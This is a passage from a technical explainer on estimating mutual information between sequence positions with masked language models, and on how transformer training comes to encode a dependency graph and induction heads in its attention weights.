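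The proof relies on rare outcomes. MI can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on MI is also a lower bound on entropy. If a distribution has an enormous number of rare outcomes, we can replace them with a much smaller set, a fixed multiple of N² outcomes, and a sample of size N will still almost never contain the same rare outcome twice. Samples from the two distributions then have the same pattern of counts, but the entropy of the second distribution is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that must give a valid lower bound for the second distribution therefore can't return a bound above that value for the first.

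This limit hardly matters for two single tokens, because even with 50,000 word types, their MI can't exceed ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. But long blocks of text can share far more information, and we would need more than 10²⁰ samples to certify an MI of 100 nats. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the required sample size grows exponentially with the MI.

McAllester and Stratos propose giving up the guarantee. They train one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then use the difference between their losses as the estimate of mutual information. This estimate may be too high or too low, but it can reach large values with a realistic amount of data.

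### Using a trained model's predictions

A masked language model predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones, so it supplies the conditional probabilities that counting can't. We can combine these with the earlier result that MI is the average KL divergence between a prediction for i made with j and one made without it. For positions i and j and the other visible tokens C, the procedure is:

1. Mask both positions, and record the model's predictions for i and for j.
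2. Fill j with one possible value v, keep i masked, and record the new prediction for i.
3. Compute the KL divergence of the new prediction for i from the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every v, and average the divergences, weighting each by the probability that the model gave v in step 1.

If q stands for the model's probabilities, the result is

$$\hat I(X_i;X_j\mid C)=\sum_v q(X_j=v\mid C)\;D\big(q(X_i\mid X_j=v,C)\,\|\,q(X_i\mid C)\big).$$

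Suppose a perfect model of the three-position chain is given X₃ = 0, with the other two positions masked. It predicts 0 with probability 0.82 for X₁ and 0.9 for X₂. If we fill X₂ with 0, the probability that X₁ is 0 rises to 0.9, and the new prediction for X₁ has a divergence of 0.036 bits from the original. If we fill X₂ with 1, that probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 1.786 bits. Weighting these divergences by the predicted probabilities for X₂ gives 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits, the conditional MI found earlier. By symmetry, X₃ = 1 gives the same result. In general, the result depends on the context C, and the conditional MI of the whole distribution is its average over many contexts.

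The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of possible values. Each row of the table gives the number of forward passes (single runs of the model) for a sequence of 100 positions.

| What we want | 20 letters | 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 21 | 50,001 |
| All pairs, with all 100 positions masked | 2,001 | 5,000,001 |
| All pairs, each given the other 98 tokens | 103,950 | 247,504,950 |

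The second line takes less computation than the third because all its pairs share the same context, so one pass with j filled in updates the predictions for every other position. The third line corresponds to the earlier test for links in a Markov random field. Computing it is practical for a protein but hardly for a sentence. Protein researchers also use a related method that takes less computation, the categorical Jacobian, which substitutes each letter and records how the model's outputs change at other positions.

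For text, Zhang and Hashimoto use Gibbs sampling instead of trying every word. They start with positions i and j masked, draw a word for i from the model and insert it, draw a word for j, then redraw i, and continue alternating. The sampled pairs replace the sum over the vocabulary.

They also prove that a well-trained model gives a good estimate of the conditional MI if the sampled words follow the true distribution. The estimate's error is at most the average KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions for i once j is revealed. For the prediction without j, they average the model's predictions over the sampled words at j. Because KL divergence is convex, this average is no further from the truth than the individual predictions are on average. The estimate's error is the difference between these two divergences, and neither can be negative, so the error can't exceed the larger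 one.

Training lowers this divergence because the masked-prediction loss equals the divergence plus a constant. But the bound may be too loose to detect weak dependence. For example, if the model's predictions are off by 0.1 bits on average, the bound doesn't distinguish a conditional MI of 0.025 bits from zero.

### One value, and the direction of KL

Another method takes much less computation because it reveals only the actual word at j. Hoover and colleagues compare the probability of the actual word at i with j visible and with j masked, which takes two passes. The log of the ratio is a PMI for this one pair of words in this context. In the chain with X₃ = 0, it is +0.134 bits if X₁ and X₂ are both 0, but −0.848 bits if X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0.

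Measuring how the whole prediction for X₁ changes uses more information, but the result is only one term of the average, so it is a noisy measure of whether the two positions are linked. In Zhang and Hashimoto's test, the full average matched grammatical links more often than the one-value PMI did (58.7% against 52.4%).

The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Putting the prediction without j first gives 0.245 bits in the chain instead of 0.211. Information theorists call this reversed average lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards). A single value of j that rules out a possible value of i makes it infinite, even when the MI is small. In Sudoku, for example, a 3 in one cell rules out a 3 in every other cell of its row. The reversed direction is therefore a poor choice for data with strict rules.

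### When the model's probabilities are wrong

A masked model's predictions can be inconsistent with each other. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two words, each either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 90% chance of being "yes", and the first word a 90% chance of being "yes" if the second is. The chance that both are "yes" is then 81%. But if the model also gives the first word a 10% chance of being "yes", and the second a 10% chance if the first is, the chance that both are "yes" is 1%, so no joint distribution fits all four predictions.

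Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why training doesn't guarantee that a masked model's predictions fit a single joint distribution. A joint distribution over L tokens from a vocabulary of size V has V^L − 1 free numbers. A model that predicts from left to right has the same number, so its predictions always define one joint distribution. A masked model that predicts each token from all the others has L(V^L − V^(L−1)). For three binary positions, the masked model has 12 free numbers and the joint distribution has 7.

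They measured the conflict with sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". The choice of colour should shift the odds of cats against dogs by the same factor as the choice of animal shifts the odds of brown against white. This factor measures dependence, so a mismatch means the estimated dependence changes with which word the model predicts. They calculated one of the eight probabilities in each set from the other seven, and the result differed from the prediction of RoBERTa, a masked model from 2019, by a factor of about 2.2 on average. In another test, UL2-20B, a larger model, gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question 14% of the time, depending on which parts of the input they masked.

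Measurements made with a trained model can reflect the model as well as the text, and newer work has the same problem. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (Taguchi, 2026) scored texts with masked language models by revealing the words from left to right and then from right to left. If a model's predictions were consistent with each other, the two totals would be equal for every text, but they weren't. Taguchi then ranked the gap for each text among the gaps for all rearrangements of its sentences. The original order ranked well below the middle with one model and slightly above it with another. Both models scored the same texts, so this difference came from the models.

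Inconsistent predictions can also produce a positive score when there is no dependence. Suppose a model predicts i as 50/50 when j is masked, but as 60/40 whatever word we put at j. The choice of word at j makes no difference, yet the average KL divergence between the predictions with j visible and the prediction with j masked is 0.029 bits. Zhang and Hashimoto instead use the average of the predictions with j visible as the baseline, which gives the correct answer of zero. The scores from i to j and from j to i can still differ, so people often add or average them, as Hoover and colleagues did.

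A second problem is that edited inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Most words make no sense at a given position, and the model's predictions after such a substitution may be arbitrary. Weighting substitutions by their probability reduces this problem, but an unweighted average counts nonsense words as much as plausible ones. Heavy masking can cause the same problem in a model trained with only about 15% of tokens masked. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, did not fully scramble their input texts for this reason. A model fitted to ordinary text would give unreliable MI estimates for fully scrambled text, and these could even be negative, though true MI cannot be.

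Even with consistent predictions and natural inputs, the procedure measures dependence in the model's distribution rather than in the data. If a model hasn't learned that a closing bracket needs an opening one, the procedure will find no MI between the two, however strongly the data links them.

### Predicting the whole matrix at once

Masked diffusion language models fill in several masked positions at a time, but they predict each position separately. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) points out that sampling from these predictions independently assumes the positions are conditionally independent given the visible text, which they generally aren't. A matrix of the mutual information between each pair of masked positions would show which ones are safe to fill together, but computing it by trying every value would take far more time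 than filling them together saves.

Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, train a small network to predict this matrix from the hidden states of the large model, which stays fixed. For training, they mask random parts of real sequences and compute the MI of every pair by brute force, as the drop in the entropy of one position when they reveal the other. The small network learns to predict these values by minimizing squared error. After training, one forward pass replaces the 730 that brute force needs for an empty Sudoku grid, or the 2,001 for a protein of 100 letters.

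They tested the estimator by using it to choose which positions to fill together, both in 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and in proteins generated with ESM-C, a protein language model with 300 million parameters. They generated 500 protein sequences, sorted them into clusters with 500 real ones, and measured how far the two sets differed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. A lower value means the generated sequences are closer to the real ones.

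| Method | Sudoku: passes | Sudoku: solved | Proteins: passes | Proteins: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position at a time | 53.9 | 61.6% | 74.8 | 0.093 |
| Four at a time | 14.9 | 52.4% | 19.1 | 0.185 |
| Guided by predicted MI | 15.2 | 63.6% | 15.3 | 0.136 |

In Sudoku, the MI-guided method needed 3.5 times fewer passes than filling one cell at a time, with no loss of accuracy. For proteins, it needed almost five times fewer, with some loss of quality. Part of the gain in Sudoku doesn't depend on MI. A method that used only the uncertainty of each cell solved 61.0% of puzzles in 15.3 passes, and the difference between this and the MI-guided result could be due to chance. At about ten passes, MI had a clearer advantage, solving 56.2% of puzzles against 51.2%.

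These results show that the predicted matrix is useful, but they don't measure how accurate its entries are, and Wang and colleagues describe their predictor as far from perfect. Its output is symmetric by design, so where the model's two directions disagree, it can at best predict their average. It also covers only pairs, so it would miss an exclusive-or among three masked positions. Extending it to text would take a lot of compute, because computing a single training example by brute force would take five million passes with 100 masked positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

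### Dependence at a distance

Estimates of MI can also show how far dependence reaches. In the copying chain, dependence weakens by a constant factor with each extra step. The chi-squared version of MI is 0.8^(2d) at distance d, or about 2 in 10 billion at distance 50.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prove that MI falls exponentially with distance for any Markov chain that can move between all its states and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. After d steps, the probability of each symbol differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to λᵈ, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. The chi-squared version of MI squares these differences, so it falls as λ²ᵈ. MI in nats is never larger than this version, so it falls at least as fast. The same holds when each visible symbol is a noisy record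 of a hidden chain, by the data processing inequality.

A grammar can keep symbols dependent over much longer distances. Suppose a text is generated as a tree, in which each symbol produces two noisy copies of itself, each of these produces two more, and so on. Two symbols 1,024 places apart typically have a common ancestor about 10 levels up, so only about 20 copying steps separate them, instead of 1,024. With a 10% chance of a flip at each step, the chi-squared value is about 0.0001, compared with 10⁻¹⁹⁸ in the chain. Because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance, dependence falls as a power law, d^(−α), instead of exponentially.

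Lin and Tegmark found roughly this pattern in English and French text, music by Bach and the human genome. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that MI in natural languages falls from about 2 bits for neighbouring symbols to 0.1–0.5 bits at distance 512. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) shows that MI in tables instead rises and falls periodically without decaying, because entries in the same column recur at regular intervals.

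Plug-in bias is a particular problem at long distances, because the true MI shrinks with distance and the bias doesn't. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) found that their uncorrected curve levelled off at long distances, as if distant words remained dependent. They fitted a power law plus a constant and subtracted the constant, which left a straight line on a log-log plot. The correction is plausible, but it assumes the power law that the straight line appears to confirm.

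The MI between two positions is also a poor guide to how much information two long passages share. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text in which every token is a copy of the first. Any two tokens have the largest possible MI at any distance, but the two halves of the text share no more information than two single tokens do. They also construct two families of Gaussian sequences in which the MI between single positions decays with distance by the same power law. The MI between adjacent blocks grows as a power of their length in one family but only as the logarithm of their length in the other.

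To measure the MI between blocks of real text, they compared the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the second half of a passage with and without the first half. This is the difference of losses that McAllester and Stratos recommended. The MI grew as a power of length, L^β, over thousands of tokens of books and Wikipedia. Lufkin and colleagues extended the range with four other models and found exponents of 0.60–0.66 for books and 0.56–0.63 for scientific papers, over three orders of magnitude in length. At these exponents, doubling the length of both blocks multiplies their MI by about 1.5. Earlier estimates based on file compression gave exponents near 0.95, so the value depends heavily on the method. The newer estimates are also only proxies for the true MI, because a model that uses distant text poorly will understate it.

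Lufkin and colleagues found that in prose, each doubling of the context helped prediction less than the one before, with the benefit falling as a power of the context length. A single power law did not fit computer code, where the benefit stayed level up to about a thousand characters, or formal proofs, where it peaked at a few hundred.

The growth of block MI with block length limits which dependency graphs could have produced a text. If each position depended directly only on its neighbour, the past would carry information about the future only through its last position, as in the copying chain, where two adjacent blocks share 0.531 bits at any length. If block MI grows as a power law, more or stronger links must therefore cross the boundary as the blocks get longer, but the growth doesn't show which positions they join.

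A model that reads from left to right has access to the past only through its stored state and the current token, so by the data processing inequality it can capture no more MI than these can hold. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stored state must grow at least as fast as L^β, which they call the L²M condition. A transformer meets it automatically because it stores keys and values for every earlier token. State-space models such as Mamba compress the past into a state of fixed size, so longer texts require a larger model. In tests on books, a transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million performed about equally at the start of 4,096-token passages, but the transformer did better towards the end. Meeting the condition doesn't ensure that a model uses what it has stored, and a large enough fixed state may still suffice for the lengths people need.

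## Why can training write a graph into attention weights?

A transformer learns its attention weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce prediction error. Nichani and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting, the gradient contains the mutual information between positions, even though no step explicitly measures how strongly two positions depend on each other. Each position's attention to its parent therefore grows fastest, and the first attention layer ends up as a copy of the hidden graph.

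### A fixed graph and a new rule for each sequence

In their task, all sequences share one hidden graph, in which links point forward and each position has at most one parent. The transition rule π changes from sequence to sequence. It is a table in which π(y | x) is the probability that a position holds y if its parent holds x. A sequence of T tokens comes about as follows:

1. Draw a new rule π at random.
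2. Fill positions 1 to T − 1 in order. If a position has a parent, draw its token from π given the parent's token. If it has none (a root), draw its token from μ, the long-run frequencies of the symbols under π.
3. Fill position T with a symbol chosen uniformly at random.
4. Draw the target, which the model has to predict, from π given the token at position T.

Every link in a sequence follows the same rule, so the sequence contains examples of that rule, but finding them requires knowing the graph. Take the tokens A B C A C A, followed by a final A. If the graph links the first six positions in pairs (1 → 2, 3 → 4, 5 → 6), A has had one child, B, so B is the best guess for the target. If the graph links the six positions in a chain, A has had two children, B and C, which are equally good guesses.

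Training can store the graph in the weights because the graph is the same for every sequence, but it can't store a rule that changes with each one. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) makes the more general point that when each sequence comes from a source with freshly drawn parameters, training can teach a transformer only what the sources have in common. The model has to infer the rest from the current sequence, which is called in-context learning.

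### A model with two attention layers

An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to a position's vector, which mixes old and new information. Nichani and colleagues use a "disentangled" transformer, which appends the output instead, so it is always clear which information a weight acts on. They prove that any transformer made only of attention layers has a disentangled equivalent with the same depth and number of heads, and vice versa.

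Two such layers can solve the task. In the first layer, every position attends to its parent and appends the parent's token to its own vector. In the second, the final position T attends equally to all positions whose parent's token matches its own token, and averages the tokens they hold. This average gives the share of each symbol among those tokens, which is the natural estimate of π. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), earlier work showed that a one-layer model needs an exponentially larger hidden dimension even when the graph is a chain.

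For the proof, Nichani and colleagues fix most of the weights at the values this solution needs and train only two tables. One holds a score Wᵢⱼ for each position i and each position j up to i, and the softmax turns these scores into the first layer's attention weights αᵢⱼ. The scores depend only on the positions, so the first layer has the same attention map for every sequence. The other table sets how strongly the second layer responds when two tokens match.

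At the start of training, all the scores W are zero, so each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. The second layer responds to matches with only a tiny strength β. The first of two training stages trains W and keeps β fixed. The second freezes W and trains the matching table.

### How mutual information gets into the gradient

Suppose the final token is x. Let zᵢ(x) be the share of position i's first-layer attention that falls on tokens equal to x. The second layer gives position i a weight proportional to exp(βzᵢ(x)). Because β is tiny, this is close to 1 + βzᵢ(x), and the predicted probability of y is approximately

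$$f(y\mid x)\approx\hat\mu(y)+\frac{\beta}{T}\sum_i\big(\mathbf 1[X_i=y]-\hat\mu(y)\big)\,z_i(x),$$

where μ̂(y) is the share of tokens in the sequence that equal y, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if position i holds y and 0 otherwise. The model thus starts by predicting how common each symbol is, whatever the final token. The small correction makes y more likely if the positions that hold y tend to attend to tokens equal to x.

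The training loss is the average of −log f(y | x), and its derivative is −1/f times the derivative of f. Raising αᵢⱼ raises zᵢ(x) only if position j holds x. In a long sequence, f is close to μ̂, which is close to μ. With S symbols, the loss therefore falls with αᵢⱼ at a rate of about (β/ST)gᵢⱼ, where

$$g_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y)}\,P(X_j=x,\,X_i=y)\right]-1.$$

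The fraction is how many times more likely y becomes when its parent is x. So gᵢⱼ is the average of this ratio over the pairs of tokens that occur at j and i, minus 1. For a parent and its child, the logarithm of the ratio is the PMI. Differentiating the logarithm leaves a reciprocal, so the gradient contains the ratio itself and gives the chi-squared version of MI instead of the KL version.

If j is the parent p of position i, the joint probability P(Xₚ = x, Xᵢ = y) is μ(x)π(y | x), which gives

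$$g_{ip}=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{x,y}\frac{\mu(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y)}\right]-1=I_{\chi^2}(X_i;X_p\mid\pi).$$

This is exactly the chi-squared MI between the position and its parent, given the rule, which would otherwise act as a hidden common cause.

For any other earlier position j, write R for the ratio π(y | x)/μ(y) and Q for P(Xⱼ = x, Xᵢ = y)/(μ(x)μ(y)). Then gᵢⱼ is the average of R × Q, with x and y drawn independently from μ, minus 1. A product is never larger than the average of the two squares, so RQ ≤ (R² + Q²)/2, and therefore

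$$g_{ij}\le\tfrac12\,I_{\chi^2}(X_i;X_p\mid\pi)+\tfrac12\,I_{\chi^2}(X_i;X_j\mid\pi).$$

The data processing inequality implies that j shares less information with i than the parent does. The right-hand side is therefore smaller than gᵢₚ, so the parent has the largest entry among the earlier positions.

The softmax then turns these entries into changes in the scores. Each score Wᵢⱼ moves in proportion to

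$$\alpha_{ij}\Big(g_{ij}-\sum_m\alpha_{im}\,g_{im}\Big),$$

so it rises if its entry is above the current weighted average and falls if it is below. The parent's entry is always above the average until the parent has all the weight. Stage 1 thus amounts to the search for the earlier position with the highest MI, a version of the Chow-Liu algorithm for a known order, although nothing in the training procedure refers to MI.

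### The gradient for a two-symbol chain

In the chain with 10% flips, both symbols are equally common. The ratio π(y | x)/μ(y) is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the two tokens agree and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if they differ. A position agrees with its parent 90% of the time and with its grandparent 82% of the time, which gives

$$g_{\text{parent}}=0.9\times1.8+0.1\times0.2-1=0.64,$$
$$g_{\text{grandparent}}=0.82\times1.8+0.18\times0.2-1=0.512.$$

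The parent's entry is the chi-squared MI of neighbours. The grandparent's entry is not its chi-squared MI, which is only 0.41, but it satisfies the bound of (0.64 + 0.41)/2 = 0.525.

A position can also attend to itself, and it always agrees with itself, so its own entry is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which is higher than its parent's. If every sequence followed the 10% rule, the first layer would learn to attend to the wrong position. This is because the target is usually the same as the final token when tokens rarely flip, so the model only needs to find copies of that token and doesn't need the graph.

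The proof excludes such shortcuts by assuming that, when the rules are averaged over many sequences, every symbol is equally likely to follow x. For example, this holds if the symbol flips 10% of the time in half the sequences and 90% of the time in the other half.

| Position that i attends to | 10% flips | 90% flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| i itself | 0.800 | −0.800 | 0 |
| Parent | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
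| Grandparent | 0.512 | −0.512 | 0 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 |

Now the parent has the highest average. At position 4 of this chain, all four weights start at 0.25, and the average entry is 0.262. The score for position 3, the parent, changes in proportion to 0.25 × (0.640 − 0.262) = 0.094. The corresponding values are 0.037 for position 1, the great-grandparent, and −0.066 for each of positions 2 and 4. Attention to the great-grandparent therefore also grows at first. Its score starts to fall once the parent has enough weight to raise the average above the great-grandparent's own entry, 0.410.

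### Positions without a parent

The token at a root is independent of all earlier tokens once we know the rule. The sum in gᵢⱼ then reduces to the sum of μ(x)π(y | x) over all x and y, which is 1, so every entry is zero. Apart from small errors that shrink with length, the scores therefore stay equal, and root i keeps giving each of the i available positions a weight of 1/i.

A root therefore has a flat row in the attention map. This is easy to recognise late in the sequence but not at the start, where position 1 must give itself a weight of 1, which looks as definite as a true link. The scores before the softmax are less ambiguous because a root's scores stay near zero.

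These early positions can also distort predictions. In the example A B C A C A A with the paired graph, position 1 appends its own A as if it were its parent's token. A second layer that responds strongly to matches would count position 1 as a child of A and predict A and B with equal probability, although A's only real child is B. Later roots distort predictions less because they append a mixture of symbols, which matches A less well than a true parent's A. In a long sequence, the few early roots hardly affect the average.

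### Induction heads

When the graph is a chain, the parent of each position is the position before it. The first layer learns to copy the previous token, and the second learns to find earlier positions whose preceding token matches the current one. If a text contains A B and later another A, the model predicts B. This two-layer mechanism is called an induction head, and researchers had already found it in trained language models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues with the view that induction heads appear abruptly during training and are the main source of in-context learning in these models.

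The theorem shows how such a mechanism could arise, at least in a simplified model, without anyone designing it. It also suggests why the mechanism is so common. In ordinary text, most links between words vary from sentence to sentence, but the previous token is always one place back, so a fixed table of positions can store that link.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes induction heads as smoothed estimators, which also use earlier contexts that only partly match the current one. Nichani and colleagues' model smooths in a simple way, because with a finite β its second layer still gives some weight to positions whose parent doesn't match.

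### What the theorem guarantees

Stage 2 sharpens the matching. Because the task treats all symbols alike, the matching table can change only through a single number, β. A position whose parent matches the final token gets e^β times the weight of one whose parent doesn't. The gradient for β also behaves like a mutual information, defined with a different convex function, and stays positive as long as children depend on their parents. So β grows, roughly up to a multiple of the logarithm of the sequence length.

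Theorem 1 combines the two stages. If the sequences are long enough and the learning rates and numbers of steps are suitable, training makes each position with a parent put all but a fraction of order 1/T of its first-layer attention on that parent. The loss also approaches its lowest possible value as the sequences get longer. Besides the condition that the rules average out, the theorem requires that every transition has probability at least γ/S, for some constant γ > 0, and that at least a fraction γ of positions have a parent. It also requires that tokens depend noticeably on their parents and that no symbol is special.

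"Long enough" refers to effective length, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree of the graph. A chain has one leaf, so its effective length is T. If nearly every position were a child of position 1, the effective length would be about 1, and the theorem would give no guarantee. Those children, however many, would all be drawn from the same row of the rule, the one for the token at position 1, so they would contain no information about the other rows.

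The guarantee for the loss is very weak at realistic lengths. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is inversely proportional to the effective length raised to the power γ/24, and γ is at most 1. Even when γ is 1, halving the bound would take a sequence about 17 million times longer. Theorem 1 therefore explains where training leads in the limit, but only experiments can show whether the same happens in short sequences.

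A companion result, Theorem 2, shows that the trained model still predicts well on long sequences that follow rules unlike those seen in training, provided that no transition is too rare. This makes sense if the weights hold the graph and a method for counting, but nothing about particular rules. The theorem doesn't cover sequences from a different graph.

### What the trained models look like

Nichani and colleagues trained the full disentangled model on sequences of 20 tokens drawn from 10 symbols. They trained all the weights simultaneously, starting from zero, for about 131,000 steps. The graphs included a chain, a set of separate pairs, and a random graph.

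The result was the solution that the proof builds in by hand. Three blocks of weights grew, and all the others stayed small:

- In the first layer, the block that compares positions with positions converged to the adjacency matrix of the graph.
- In the second layer, the block that compares the final token with the appended parent tokens converged to the identity matrix, meaning that each symbol matches only itself.
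- In the output layer, another identity block passed on the average of the matching tokens.

To measure this more precisely, they trained on 20 random graphs, each with three symbols and 20 positions. On average, half the positions in a graph were roots, and each of the rest had a randomly chosen earlier position as its parent. The mean attention weight on the true parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Uniform attention would give about 0.14. The graph is therefore clearly visible in the weights, although about a sixth of the attention goes to other positions.

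They also tried a more standard transformer, which adds the layer outputs instead of appending them and has a feed-forward network between the two attention layers. Its first-layer attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, again came close to the adjacency matrix. But in the random graph, the roots attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. Someone who didn't know the graph would have inferred a false link from position 1 to each root. The zero entries of the gradient explain why a root has no preferred position in the simplified model, but they don't determine where unneeded attention goes in a larger model.

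### Does the result depend on the way of training?

The proof seems to use separate stages and fixed weights only for convenience, since the experiments did not use them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives some further support for studying a few weights at a time. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of all weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head.

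They also show that the training time before the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so a context ten times longer takes about a hundred times as much training. Nichani and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the corresponding time, which grows faster, with about the 3.5th power of the length for a chain, if the learning rate stays the same.

Progress can also stall when all weights train together. A model that ignores token order and predicts each symbol's frequency does better than chance, and stage 1 starts from this solution. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites a result that such counting solutions are near-stationary points of training, where the gradient is almost zero. An attention map from a model stalled there may show no graph, even if one would appear later.

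The proof's assumption of unlimited data may be more important. Nichani and colleagues use the population loss, the exact average over all possible sequences, so chance patterns in a training set can't affect what the model learns. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies limited data in a simpler task, where a single attention layer must output the previous token at every position. With 20 training sequences, attention stayed uniform. At around 300, the loss dropped suddenly and the correct pattern began to appear, and by 800 the pattern was sharp. Without the softmax, the change was gradual.

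The threshold of 300 is specific to their setup, but the abrupt change matters for reading attention maps. In the theorem, any advantage the parent has over other positions is enough, because training continues until attention concentrates on the parent. When there is too little data to cross the threshold, a real dependency may not be visible in the attention weights, so a flat map is weak evidence that the positions are independent.

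### Does the result depend on the data?

The most obvious restriction is that each position can have at most one parent. A single head can copy only one parent's token cleanly, so several parents require several heads, and the proof must then show how different heads learn to attend to different parents. *Unveiling Induction Heads*, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, and *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) extend the theory to multiple parents.

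Another restriction is that every link follows the same rule as the target. In the formula for gᵢⱼ, the ratio comes from the rule that generates the target, while the joint probability comes from the two positions. Suppose the link from p to i had its own rule, with a flip probability of 10% or 90% chosen independently of the target's rule. The two positions would still have a chi-squared MI of 0.64. But the gradient entry would be 0.64 when the two rules are the same and −0.64 when they are opposite, so it would average to zero. The model would learn nothing about this link, because knowing it wouldn't help to predict the target.

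The gradient therefore measures how useful a link is for prediction, which equals the MI only because all the links share one rule. A real language model has to predict every token, not just the last, so more links help it do this. But there is still no general reason for its attention weights to rank links by MI.

The first layer in the proof also attends by position alone. Its table has a separate score for each pair of positions, so it can store any graph with one parent per position, but it has no scores for positions beyond the training length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a similar two-stage result for a model closer to current practice, whose scores depend only on the distance between two positions. Such scores couldn't represent a graph in which some positions depend on the one before and others on the one five places back. The paper's proof covers only chains, where the right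 distance is always 1, and assumes that the other parts of the model already work nearly perfectly.

The task differs from real text most in that all its sequences share one graph. In a sentence, the subject may be one word before the verb or ten. Suppose that each position depends on the one before it in 60% of sequences and on the one two places back in the other 40%, with the same mixture of 10% and 90% flips as in the table. The gradient averages over all sequences, so the entry is 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 for the previous position and 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256 for the position two places back. All other entries are smaller. The first layer would therefore put all its attention on the previous position. Its map would be wrong for 40% of the sequences, and it would be impossible to tell which ones from the weights.

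*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) and *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticise the fixed graph because the same two words can have different relationships in different contexts. Both papers instead study transformers that must infer the links from the prompt.

Experiments by Feder and Urbanke give an idea of how much harder this is. In their data, each symbol encodes a pair of hidden values that change independently of each other, so a model has to learn which symbols belong together rather than which positions do. When this code was the same in all sequences, two-layer transformers came close to the best possible predictions. When each sequence had a new code, two such models lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that knew the source exactly. This was slightly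 worse than the 0.124 bits lost by a method that ignores the code. Eight-layer models with more training lost only 0.040 bits, close to the optimum of 0.038.

They also tested what happens when a structure in the weights no longer fits the data. They trained a model on one fixed code with 64 symbols, then tested it on sequences with randomly relabelled symbols. In one version, the model's loss was still 2.309 bits per token after 1,024 tokens. An ideal predictor that wrongly assumed the old code had nearly the same loss, 2.299 bits, so the transformer behaved as though it could not stop using the old code. The first layer in the proof by Nichani and colleagues has the same limitation by construction. Its attention doesn't depend on the tokens, so if the graph changed after training, the attention map would still show the old one.

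## What happens when a position depends on several others?

When a position has two parents, a head that splits its weight between them passes on a mixture that doesn't show which parent held which token. The usual solution is one head per parent. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* constructs a model like this for chains in which each token depends on the k tokens before it. Head h in the first layer always copies the token h places back, and a single head in the second layer compares the copied tokens. But *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) shows that one head per layer can be enough if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of k.

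These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training must still assign different parents to different heads. Whether it does depends on what the training objective rewards.

### Head collapse

With one parent per position, training amounts to a search for the earlier position with the highest MI. In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues turn this search into an explicit objective and ask what happens with K heads:

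$$L=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\sum_{i,j} I(X_i;X_j)\,\alpha^{\ell}_{ij}$$

Here αˡᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j in head ℓ. To maximise L, each head must put all of row i's weight on the position with the largest MI. Because all the heads use the same MI table, they all put their weight on the same parent and miss any others, which is called head collapse. In an experiment with ten positions, most of them with two parents, two heads trained this way learned identical attention maps, with both the KL and the chi-squared version of MI. Starting the heads from different weights wouldn't solve the problem, because collapse maximises L.

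For example, suppose position 3 has positions 1 and 2 as parents, and each token is 0 or 1. Position 3 is 1 with probability 80% if both parents are 1, 70% if only position 1 is, 30% if only position 2 is, and 20% if neither is. Each parent is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two match 60% of the time. Position 3 then matches position 1 76% of the time (0.205 bits of MI) and position 2 60% of the time (0.029 bits), so both attention heads attend to position 1.

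### Giving each head its own parent

Cheng and colleagues avoid this collapse by giving each head a description of the relationship it should look for. They number the parents of each position from earliest to latest and assume that every child follows the same rule π. The marginal transition kernel of the ℓ-th parent is the probability of the child's token y given only that parent's token x:

$$\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_K:\;x_\ell=x}\pi(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_K)\,\frac{M(x_1,\dots,x_K)}{\mu(x)}$$

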